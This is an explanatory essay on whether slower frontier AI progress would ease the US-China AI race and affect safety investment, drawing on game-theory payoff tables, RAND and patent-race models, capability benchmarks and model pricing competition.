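# Would slower AI progress cool the US-China AI race, and what does race thinking do to safety?

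## What the question asks and where the US-China contest stands

The United States and China produce most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI), and politicians, executives and journalists commonly describe the two countries as being in a race. The term covers several contests. Companies compete for customers and for the best model, while the two governments compete for economic and military strength. All of them watch the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time. Many people who fear what frontier AI could do also fear that haste leads developers to neglect safety, and some hope that slower progress would ease the pressure to rush.

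If the pace of frontier AI progress halved next year, would officials in Washington and Beijing, and the people who run OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and Moonshot, feel less need to hurry? And would they put more into making their systems safe? The first answer may not settle the second, because a calmer contest might leave safety budgets unchanged and a frightening one might raise them. Much depends on why progress slowed, what each side thinks it stands to lose, and how close the trailing side is to the leader.

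### What makes a contest a race

A race is a contest in which each side speeds up because it expects to lose something important if the other arrives first. How hard the sides push depends partly on the prize, meaning how much better off the first to arrive is than the second. It also depends on the gap between leader and follower, which analysts measure in capability or in months, on how fast the frontier moves, and on what each side believes about the other. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is racing will behave much as it would if the rival were. A slowdown directly changes how fast the frontier moves, but whether it eases the pressure depends on how it affects the prize, the gap and the beliefs.

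Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, distinguish between definite and indefinite races. A definite race, such as a marathon, has a clear end, the order of the runners at the halfway mark hardly matters, and nobody can reverse the result. An indefinite race has no end, relative position matters the whole time, and the loser can recover. Their example of an indefinite race is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain launched the battleship HMS Dreadnought in 1906 and Germany hurried to build its own, but neither country gained an edge that the other could not undo.

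Prasad and Welch place AI in the indefinite class and conclude that the United States must stay ahead at every moment, because even a brief Chinese lead might tempt Beijing to move against Taiwan. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) start from the same premise and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. If there is no finish line, they argue, a lead is useful at the margin, as in any industry, and is no reason to stop weighing costs and benefits in the ordinary way. The two pairs disagree about how much harm a temporary disadvantage can do and how long a lead lasts. Arbel and Tokson think leads in AI disappear quickly. OpenAI said little about how it had built o1, its first reasoning model (a system that works through a problem at length before answering), but its release in September 2024 showed competitors that the approach worked. The Chinese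 company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, because those depend on factories and practical know-how that are hard to copy.

The AI contest could have a finish line if a system became good enough to improve itself and each improvement sped up the next. A lead of a few months might then grow until no rival could close it. Arbel and Tokson doubt this. They argue that returns to scale in AI have so far diminished and that hardware and electricity would hold the process back. The question is unsettled, and the answer affects whether there is reason to treat the contest as a race with a finish line, like a marathon, or as a competition without one, like shipbuilding.

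The word "race" also covers two contests, one between companies and one between states. The closest rivals among companies at the frontier are American, and they stand to lose customers, staff and investors. States compete for military and economic power, and they can use export controls, public money and law. The two contests are connected, since companies cite China when they lobby and governments rely on companies to build AI. But a truce between Washington and Beijing would not by itself stop OpenAI from trying to beat Google. The two governments also may not want the same thing, since it is disputed whether China's leaders are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people.

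### Limits, choices and agreements

AI progress could slow for different reasons. A technical slowdown comes from limits on methods, data, chips, power or money, and nobody chooses it. In a unilateral slowdown, one company or state decides to develop AI more slowly while its rivals carry on. Pacing is an arrangement in which rivals each develop AI no faster than safety work can keep up.

These differ most in what the other side learns from them. When a research method stops producing progress, a rival learns nothing about anyone's intentions and may look for a better method. When a company chooses to hold back a model, its rivals learn that it is willing to give something up and that they have a chance to gain ground. Pacing removes that chance, but each party then needs a way to check that the others are keeping to it. Evidence about one kind of slowdown therefore says little about the others,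 and people who argue over whether "slowing down" would help are often picturing different events. Some real cases are mixed. American limits on chip exports, for instance, slow Chinese developers through a chip shortage, but one that Washington chose to create.

### Zero-sum framing and two dilemmas

Zero-sum framing describes AI as a contest in which any gain for one side is an equal loss for the other. The White House's 2025 *AI Action Plan* claims that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson). This comes close to zero-sum framing because two countries cannot both dominate.

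A simple game-theory model shows what this framing leaves out. Each side either holds back or races. The winner gains 10 and the loser loses 10, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. The numbers are invented, and each cell lists the American payoff first.

| Zero-sum contest | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, +10 |
| **US races** | +10, −10 | 0, 0 |

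The two sides' payoffs sum to zero in every cell of the matrix, so there is no outcome in which both lose. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and mutual restraint leaves them no better off than mutual racing, so they have no reason to negotiate.

Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the winner's system escapes control, and that each side would then lose 90. A side that races alone can expect 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90, which is 5. The side that holds back can expect −0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90, which is −14. If both race, each can expect −4.5.

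| Prisoner's dilemma (5% risk) | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 0, 0 | −14, +5 |
| **US races** | +5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is still each side's best choice whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. The only equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its choice alone, is for both to race. An unenforced promise to hold back would do little because each side does better by breaking it, so an agreement would need inspections and penalties.

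Raise the risk to 20% and the structure changes.

| Trust dilemma (20% risk) | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **US races** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

Racing now brings a loss of 10 if the rival holds back, so a side that expects restraint does best to hold back too. A side that expects its rival to race does better to race, because racing then brings a loss of 18 and holding back a loss of 26. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. It has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing. The difficulty is assurance, because each side must be confident enough in the other's restraint to risk holding back.

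Let W be the gain from winning, D the loss in a disaster and p the chance of disaster. Racing alone beats mutual restraint as long as (1 − p)W is greater than pD, or p is below W/(W + D). With the numbers above, that threshold is 10/100, or 10%. If disaster were 99 times as bad as winning is good, a 1% risk would be enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. The loser's loss is not in the formula. Dread of a rival's victory makes misplaced trust more harmful, but it gives no reason to race against a rival who really is holding back.

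Each side acts on the payoffs it believes in, so a race can start even if only one side thinks the risk is low. If American leaders put the risk at 5% and Chinese leaders put it at 20%, the Americans race whatever the Chinese do, and the Chinese, knowing this, race as well. A slowdown that gave researchers time to reduce the risk from 20% to 5% would make everyone safer, but it would also restore the temptation to race. The model is crude. Each side chooses only once, between racing and holding back, with nothing in between, and only the first system's safety matters. Still, it shows that calling the AI race a prisoner's dilemma involves a guess about how dangerous the technology is.

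### What counts as safety investment

Safety investment means the money, staff, computing power and time spent making AI systems safe, including delays accepted for that purpose. For a company, this covers research on controlling its models, testing before release, security against theft, and sales it gives up by restricting access. For a government, it covers public testing bodies, research grants and the staff to enforce rules.

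Some recent examples are easy to classify. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that outside evaluators, including the AI Security Institute and METR, tested Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released them in November 2026. OpenAI limited its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, and so turned some buyers away. Other cases are harder. Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than its predecessor, a figure that TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) repeats. The figure alone doesn't show whether the safeguards are better aimed or looser. Restricted access can also serve a company's reputation as well as the public. Anyone who claims that a race has cut safety investment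 has to say which kind of investment fell.

### The contest in December 2026

The best general measure of pace is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles by combining scores from many tests into a single scale. GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, scores 150. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen at a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year. An older Epoch AI analysis puts the break at April 2024, with gains of about 8 points a year before it and about 15 after. The exact date of the break is debatable, but by either analysis the pace roughly doubled and has held since.

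Companies continued to release models through November, after an autumn in which some had paused part of their work. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models within ten days, by TecAdmin's count, and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in the same period. Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a programming test, compared with 56.3% for the previous version, Hindustan Times reported. Companies' own test results deserve some suspicion, but Fable 5.2 also ranked first on the independent Artificial Analysis index, passing Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS.

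Every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to an Epoch AI comparison that appears to date from around the start of 2026. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open models, so this gap is a fair proxy for China's position, but it is imperfect because Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed.

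The four-month lag and the 8-point gap do not quite match, since 8 points would take nearly seven months at 14 points a year. This is probably because the frontier moves in jumps, and an open model's lag is measured from the date when a closed model jumped past that level. It therefore matters whether a gap is given in months or points. The lag also varies by test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page records that open models trailed by about seven months on a test that has models reason about photographs of furniture assembly.

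The data behind Epoch AI's September trend allow a more recent and direct comparison. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, with a score of 157.3. The first American model to score higher was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which reached 158.6 in March. The lag was therefore a little over four months, at the short end of the historical range. Kimi K3 is about 5 points behind Claude Fable 5, the highest scorer in the data, though their margins of error just overlap. The comparison doesn't include any of the November models, so the lag in December could be somewhat longer or shorter.

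Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey, suggests a much closer contest. The best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, adds that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. This seems to conflict with Epoch's finding that every frontier model was American because the two measure different things. Stanford's comparison uses scores from Arena, as Rogelberg (2026) explains in *Fortune*, and Arena ranks models by having people choose between pairs of answers. A model can win these votes with clear and pleasant replies and still fail hard problems in mathematics or programming. A percentage difference between Arena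 ratings also has no natural meaning, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Epoch's index, which puts China months behind, is the better guide to who could first build something dangerous or decisive.

Spending is far more lopsided. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts private American investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025. The Next Web noted that the same report's figure for China was $12.4 billion, a ratio of about 23 to one. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* pointed out that state guidance funds, through which Chinese authorities steer money into favoured industries, complicate the comparison, so the true ratio is probably smaller. By Stanford HAI's count, the American government awarded only about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. Because American AI funding is overwhelmingly private, Washington could not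 slow the race much by trimming its own AI budget. None of these totals separates safety work from the rest.

Frontier progress has not slowed on most measures, so whether slower progress would cool the race is mainly a hypothetical question. The period before reasoning models offers a rough comparison, because halving the current pace of 14 points a year to 7 would return the frontier to about its pace at that time. Prasad and Welch wrote their case for American competition in that period, when GPT-4 still set the standard. People were already arguing then that the United States could not risk a pause, though the systems were much weaker and the prize looked further off.

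## The case that slower progress would cool the race

Slower AI progress would probably not remove the urge to race, but it could weaken it. Governments and companies accept the expense and danger of hurrying because they believe that AGI is near, that it will arrive suddenly, and that whoever has it first will keep a lasting advantage. Slower progress would undermine each of these beliefs, and without them haste is much harder to justify.

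In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) lay out the argument for racing before criticizing it. Supporters of racing assume that developers can build AGI soon and that controlling it would bring a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. They also assume that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is racing for it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't count competition without such an advantage as an AGI race, because the losers could eventually catch up.

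### A more distant prize

An invented example shows why distance matters. Suppose that speeding up raises a side's chance of arriving first by 0.1, that the prize is worth 100, and that each year of waiting takes 10% off its present value. Speeding up costs 5. The side speeds up when:

gain in chance of winning × value of prize × 0.9^(years to the prize) > cost

Racing is worthwhile only if the prize is less than about six and a half years away. The left side is 7.3 when the prize is three years away and 2.1 when it is 15 years away.

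A modest slowdown may therefore change nothing. Halving the pace of progress would move a prize from three years away to six, but the left side would still be 5.3, so the government would keep racing. If the prize were five years away, the same halving would move it to ten and lower the left side from 5.9 to 3.5, and the government would stop racing. A more patient government, which takes only 3% a year off the value of a future prize, would still race for one 15 years away, because the left side would be 6.3. The calculation applies only to a slowdown that affects both countries, since a unilateral one leaves the rival as close to the prize as before.

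Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, reached a similar result with a different method. They simulated a population of developers who copy whichever strategy does best. Developers reach AI supremacy through a series of steps. The first to finish each step gets a small benefit, and the first to finish the last step also gets a large prize. Careless developers save resources and move faster by skipping precautions, but they risk a setback that wipes out their gains. In the main example, the prize is 10,000 and the benefit at each step is 4. Over 100 steps the prize averages 100 per step, far more than the ordinary benefit, but over a million steps it averages only 0.01 and hardly matters.

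In Han and colleagues' model, when the prize was near and carelessness made developers 1.5 times as fast, careless strategies spread unless the risk of a setback exceeded about 78%. Precautions would have left everyone better off once the risk passed 33%, so between 33% and about 78% the race pushed developers into a worse outcome. When the prize was distant and the risk was 60%, careful strategies took over. However, the simulated developers imitate strategies with higher payoffs and do not fear domination by a rival. When the risk was low, skipping precautions in a long race made the population better off, so a long race does not always call for more caution.

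### Smaller steps and shorter-lived leads

Slower progress may also reduce what the winner gains. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI development as a series of capability levels. Domination may require a wide gap, such as level 30 against level 15, though people who favour racing seem to imagine a level at which a one-level lead would be enough. A follower four months behind trails by two-thirds of a level if the frontier rises one level every six months, but by only a third of a level if each level takes a year. A 15-level gap would require a lead of seven and a half years at the faster pace and 15 years at the slower one.

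A trailing state also has ways to stop a lead from growing. It can steal the leader's model, train its own on that model's answers, or sabotage a data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels, well short of what would keep out a determined state. More time would give rivals more chances to use these methods, making a lasting advantage less likely, though theft and sabotage would do little to calm the rivalry.

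Slow progress isn't necessarily gradual, however. Ten slow years could end in a sudden jump, through a single discovery or AI that starts to improve itself rapidly, and someone who expects such a jump has reason to keep racing until it comes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a jump would also make people more likely to lose control of the leading system, in which case nobody would gain the advantage. That risk makes winning the race less attractive, provided that leaders take it seriously.

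Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoff tables show how much the case for restraint depends on the size of the prize. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They then cut mutual racing to 1 to reflect the dangers, and racing alone to 3 because it is doubtful that the winner would gain dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But in the new table, racing and restraint are worth the same if the rival holds back, and racing is worth more if the rival races, so racing is still the safer choice. Racing alone would have to be worth less than 3, because the prize is smaller or the danger greater, before restraint became the better reply to restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also rely partly on a point outside the table, that racing by one country makes its rival more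 likely to race too.

### What a country earns on the way to AGI

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), presents a model that explicitly includes timing. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff A. The other receives B, which is smaller but still positive because it can adopt the technology. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer harm c when AGI arrives, representing misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

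In the simplest version, each country chooses once whether to accelerate. A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of being first, and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria, as in the trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in nearly every field) already presents a trust dilemma, because the assumptions that make it worth racing for also make the race extremely dangerous.

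The second version runs over many rounds. In each round there is a chance p that AGI does not arrive, and both countries know it. They then collect a return from the ordinary progress they have made and go on to the next round. If both keep to the baseline, each earns C. If both accelerate, each earns D. A country that accelerates alone earns F, while its slower rival earns E. When each country fixes its pace at the start and keeps to it, mutual restraint is stable if:

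(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c < (C − F) × p/(1 − p)

The left side is the net gain from accelerating alone when AGI arrives. On the right, C − F is how much more a country earns per round by holding back than by accelerating alone, and p/(1 − p) is the number of rounds of ordinary returns it can expect before AGI arrives. A technical slowdown raises p and so increases that number. With one round a year, an expected wait of three years gives two rounds of returns, and a wait of 15 years gives 14.

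Suppose, again with invented numbers, that A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. Accelerating alone is then worth 12 before the shared cost. The table shows the total gain from accelerating alone, and restraint is stable where that gain is negative.

| Shared cost and yearly returns | AGI expected in 3 years | AGI expected in 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost 8; holding back earns 1 more a year** | +2 | −10 |
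| **Cost 8; accelerating alone earns 1 more a year** | +6 | +18 |
| **Cost 15; holding back earns 1 more a year** | −5 | −17 |
| **Cost 15; accelerating alone earns 1 more a year** | −1 | +11 |

In the first row, a longer wait leads to cooperation because the returns from restraint add up until they outweigh the attraction of being first. In the last row, the same delay ends cooperation. Fear of a disaster when AGI arrives keeps both countries cautious if AGI is three years away, but over 15 years the extra money from moving fast outweighs that fear. If C and F were equal, the length of the wait would make no difference, because the model doesn't discount the prize itself.

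Much depends, then, on whether a country earns more in the meantime by hurrying. It probably does in today's market, where companies sell each generation of models and a better model attracts customers. Holding back could earn more if hurried products caused accidents and the public turned against them. Abraham and colleagues consider such a backlash, but as something that might make a country lose its lead.

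The threat of punishment makes restraint more likely. If both countries promise to accelerate permanently once either breaks the agreement, and AGI is distant enough, cooperation can hold as long as each gains more from shared restraint than from a shared race, regardless of what it could gain by racing alone. But the threat works only if each country can detect the other's acceleration. And if both would gain more from a shared race than from shared restraint, a longer wait for AGI still favours racing.

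Abraham and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications. Their model gives both countries the same view of the risks and rewards and keeps p fixed, although accumulated research might make AGI more likely each year. Acceleration in the model changes who gets AGI but not when. The countries' decisions also depend on the downsides they perceive, and people don't always respond to these as a model predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran a laboratory race in which raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often players chose unsafe development.

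A later RAND paper gives less reason to expect that time alone will help. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also models the United States and China. In its single-round version, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" produced by AGI breakthroughs, repeated rounds and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each makes the contest less stable. Repetition can support restraint in the model by Abraham and colleagues, so the two models differ on what a longer contest would do. Slower progress might still help in Root's model if it made wonder weapons rarer or more remote. The conditions for cooperation appear only in his last version, where dangers such as misuse and loss of control accumulate, and fear of them gives both countries a reason to limit the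 spread of the technology.

### More research time at each capability level

Slower progress could make AI safer even if the rivals remained just as hostile. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development runs twice as fast, each generation of AI is at the frontier for half as long. Researchers then have half as long to study it and use it in their own work before the next arrives. If each generation lasts 12 months instead of six, researchers have five years to work with the first five generations before the sixth arrives, instead of two and a half.

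The usual objection is that safety research depends on frontier progress. Findings about weak systems may not apply to strong ones, and stronger systems may become useful safety researchers. OpenAI once planned to build an automated researcher, roughly as capable as a person, to help make more powerful systems safe. If safety work can advance only when a new model appears, slower AI progress would also slow safety work.

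This is a good reason to doubt that a delay with weak models would solve problems that only strong models reveal, but it doesn't refute the argument about having more time at each level of capability. Researchers in a slower world would still get the stronger model, and would have longer to study it before the next one. Doubling that time could produce less than twice the benefit, since the easiest discoveries may come in the first few months. But some work can't be sped up much, however capable the models are. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's examples are passing laws, negotiating with rival states and adapting institutions.

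How much of this benefit remains depends on what causes the slowdown. A chip shortage would leave less computing power for safety experiments as well as for training. If researchers instead ran out of good ways to improve models, companies might move staff from safety to the search for new ideas. A technical slowdown also gives testers more time to find a problem without giving anyone the authority or will to act on it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, drawing on work by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, note that testing a model for danger is of little use if nobody can hold it back when it fails.

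### Whether leaders would notice, and what they want

The argument about timing works only if decision-makers notice that progress has slowed. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whatever its true state. A leader could react to a rumour of a secret Chinese breakthrough even if every published test showed progress slowing. Published figures also leave room for different beliefs, since Stanford's AI Index suggests a much closer race than Epoch AI's estimates do.

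Political scientist Sarah Kreps goes further in her chapter, arguing that a slow approach to AGI could be more dangerous than a fast one. Much AI progress is hidden in private code, data and computing clusters, so it is harder for states to track than a rival's missiles. If everyone expects AGI for a long time and nobody knows who is close, states have more time to misjudge each other. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would prefer faster development in which governments could observe rivals' test results and the scale of their training.

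In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, treats speed itself as a danger. He writes that companies had typically come to give outside testers between a few days and a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they sometimes held models back for many months. He attributes part of the change to better-organised testing but thinks competition also contributed. His evidence suggests that a fast pace takes away time that safety research needs. Kreps objects mainly to secrecy, so slow progress that rivals could observe would avoid much of the danger she describes. A slowdown might do little to calm anyone if nobody outside the laboratories could confirm it.

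The argument's other weak point is its assumption about the prize. If governments mainly want ordinary economic and military strength, they can start gaining it from AI now, and delaying AGI by ten years would reduce that benefit only a little. In the invented example above, an advantage worth only 60 but available this year gives 0.1 × 60, or 6, which still exceeds the cost of 5. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may be more focused on frontier models and China on using AI widely. A country with China's priorities could keep building data centres, fitting AI into factories and developing drones with the models it already had. Slower frontier progress might even help it, by giving its companies longer to use each generation of models before a better one appeared elsewhere.

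## The case that rivalry would continue or sharpen

Rivalry between the United States and China might survive a slowdown in AI progress in two ways. The follower could catch up while the leader struggled to advance, which would give both a reason to push harder, since close contests are often the hardest fought. Or the two sides might shift from competing over who has the best model to competing over prices, chips, factories and exports.

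### How a slowdown changes the gap

If the follower is four months behind a frontier that rises 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the gap is 5 points (15 × 4/12). The table shows what happens if one or both sides slow to 5 points a year.

| Who slows | Leader's points per year | Follower's points per year | Gap after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | 15 | 15 | 5 points |
| **Only the leader** | 5 | 15 | 0 points |
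| **Both** | 5 | 5 | 5 points |
| **Only the follower** | 15 | 5 | 10 points |

If only the leader slows, the follower gains 10 points a year on it and catches up in six months. If both slow, the gap stays at 5 points, but the follower's lag grows from four months to 12 because it takes longer to reach the leader's current level.

The effect of a technical slowdown therefore depends on its cause. A worldwide shortage of chips or electricity would hold back both sides. If researchers ran out of ideas, the leader would stall first, because the follower would still be repeating work that someone else had already done. But a company that has been copying has less to copy as it gets closer, so the follower might soon slow down too. If progress at the frontier stalls, a tie seems more likely than a new leader.

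Copying also affects the gap when both slow. If the follower trails because it needs four months to work out what the leader did and reproduce it, it stays four months behind, but at 5 points a year that is a gap of only 1.7 points. If it trails because it has less computing power, the 5-point gap is more likely to persist.

Chinese developers seem to be in both positions. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that American export controls had slowed Chinese AI by making computing power scarce. Chinese companies were still close behind, probably through a mix of more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Chan thinks distillation is only part of the explanation, because it can improve a model only so far and Chinese researchers have published real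 innovations.

Some limits hold back only the country that is behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that tighter American rules on renting out chips in Asia, together with stronger defences against distillation, could widen China's lag to as much as nine months. That might calm Washington but is unlikely to have the same effect on Beijing. According to Chan, earlier controls prompted China to try to build nearly its whole chip supply chain at home. The controls slowed Chinese AI in the short run, but they also started a second race, over chips. Chinese companies supplied 41% of the country's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% of that market before 2023.

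### Why near-equals push hardest

In the 1980s, economists studied close contests by modelling patent races, in which firms pay for research and the first to make a discovery takes the reward. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, found that much depends on whether the follower can overtake the leader. If it can't, and the reward is too small for both firms to profit from doing the research to the end, even a tiny head start makes the follower give up. The leader will always be the first to reach the point where staying in is profitable, so the follower knows that it will eventually have to quit and has no reason to start. This holds even if luck plays a part and the follower is nearly as likely to make the discovery.

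Overtaking becomes possible when firms learn of each other's efforts only after a delay. In another model by Fudenberg and colleagues, each firm chooses in every period whether to stop, take one step or sprint two steps, and a sprint costs more than twice as much as a step. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has gone further wins, and if they have gone equally far, each has an even chance. Suppose the prize is 100, a step costs 8, a sprint costs 20 and the leader has one step to go. These numbers are invented, but the firms' behaviour follows from the model.

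| Follower's position | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| **Level with the leader** | Sprints | Sprints |
| **One step behind** | Sprints 60% of the time, otherwise takes one step | Sprints 24% of the time, otherwise gives up |
| **Two or more steps behind** | Takes one step | Gives up |

A follower one step behind can tie only if it sprints and the leader takes a single step. A tie is worth 50 to the follower and a sprint costs 20, so sprinting breaks even if the leader takes a single step 40% of the time. The leader can't see whether the follower is sprinting, so it often sprints when it doesn't need to. A larger prize makes both run harder when they are close, but changes nothing when they are two or more steps apart. But the faster the firms learn what their rivals are doing, the smaller the gap at which a follower gives up. This adds some support to Sarah Kreps's complaint that secrecy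 is what makes slow progress dangerous.

Other models of the period gave broadly similar results. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that when there is a finishing line and one indivisible prize, the winner often behaves as if it had no rival. The rival matters more when progress is uncertain. Their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) found that the leader tries harder than the follower, and that efforts increase as the gap shrinks. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, reached the same result for a race with two stages. Players in a laboratory version by Kassab and Xie (2025) also tried hardest when tied.

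If these models are a fair guide, slowing only the leader would make the contest fiercer by bringing a distant follower within reach. Slowing both could have the opposite effect, because a follower that sprinted would make less progress and find it harder to make up the same 5 points before the leader noticed.

Most industries have no finishing line, but rivalry between near-equals seems to encourage investment there too. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, studied 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by citations from later patents, and competition by how thin profit margins were. As competition increased, innovation rose and then fell, peaking near the median level of competition. Because innovation can itself change how competitive an industry is, they also used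 changes in competition that came from government policy, such as Thatcher's privatisations and the European single market, and found a similar curve. Industries whose firms were technologically close innovated more at every level of competition.

Aghion and colleagues argue that evenly matched firms undercut each other and earn little, so they gain a lot by pulling ahead, which the paper calls escaping competition. A firm that is behind gains less from catching up, because it would then face a price war. Fiercer competition therefore encourages evenly matched firms to innovate but discourages those that are behind.

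The model also shows what happens when copying gets easier. Let g be the profit that a firm gains by pulling ahead, and h the rate at which a follower catches up without doing any research. Each of two level firms then puts in an effort of:

√(h² + 2g) − h

With g at 0.5 and competition at its fiercest, each firm's effort is 1 if copying is impossible and about 0.62 if h, the ease of copying, is 0.5. Firms try less hard when copying is easy because a lead is worth less. But they are also level more often, about 35% of the time instead of 17%. In this model the frontier moves only when one firm breaks a tie, so easier copying makes it move about 25% faster overall. Theft and imitation may shorten leads, but they could also keep returning the rivals to a tie, where both have reason to invest.

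### What a patent race leaves out

British brewers, carmakers and steel firms differ greatly from frontier AI developers, and the economic models were built for markets like theirs. In those markets, the loser of a patent race usually wastes its research budget at worst, and no firm's research threatens everyone else.

Adding such a threat can reverse the result. Suppose that in the invented race above, every sprint also carries a 10% chance of a disaster in which each firm would lose 400, an expected loss of 40 each. Two level firms with one step to go can now expect 42 each if both take a single step. If one sprints instead, it wins for certain but can expect only 100 − 20 − 40, or 40. Steady progress is now an equilibrium, even though the firms are level. If the expected loss were only 20, sprinting alone would be worth 60, and the firms would again have reason to sprint. A narrow gap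 makes haste more tempting, but it doesn't determine what two governments would do if both took the danger seriously.

Quitting is also too easy in the models. A firm that drops out of a patent race can make something else, but a government that fears domination may keep going however far behind it is. Chinese developers have kept going despite years behind the frontier and far less private investment, so it would be unwise to expect a wide gap to make China give up. The finding that closely matched rivals compete harder is easier to apply to AI, because it requires only that each side gain something by pulling ahead.

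### From better models to cheaper ones

If both countries had similar models, buyers would care more about price, and this is already happening. Liu (2026), in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, reports that OpenAI was cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and Terra by 20%, and that Anthropic had dropped a planned price increase for Sonnet 5. Companies price their models by the token, which is a fragment of a word. A million output tokens cost $10 from Sonnet 5 and $4.40 from GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Zhipu. One entrepreneur told Liu that GLM-5.2 was as good as Claude for about 70% of his daily work.

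In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese. Yet Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories. Customers apparently still pay more for American models when the work is hard enough. If frontier progress slowed, cheaper models would have time to catch up on hard tasks too. That would threaten the premium for American models, and American companies would have to find another advantage.

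Chan argues, including in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, that China has been competing on other terms all along, with its developers and officials caring most about efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines. This is partly because Chinese companies have much less computing power and have to get more out of it. Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched GPT-5 on complex reasoning tasks, probably with far less computing power, using a method that lets a model focus on only part of the text in front of it.

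As evidence of competition over adoption, Chan cites Chinese models overtaking American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. For physical machines, he cites the robot maker Unitree, which announced that it had built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and a $138 billion national investment fund that has robotics among its main targets. Much of this competition would continue even if progress at the frontier slowed.

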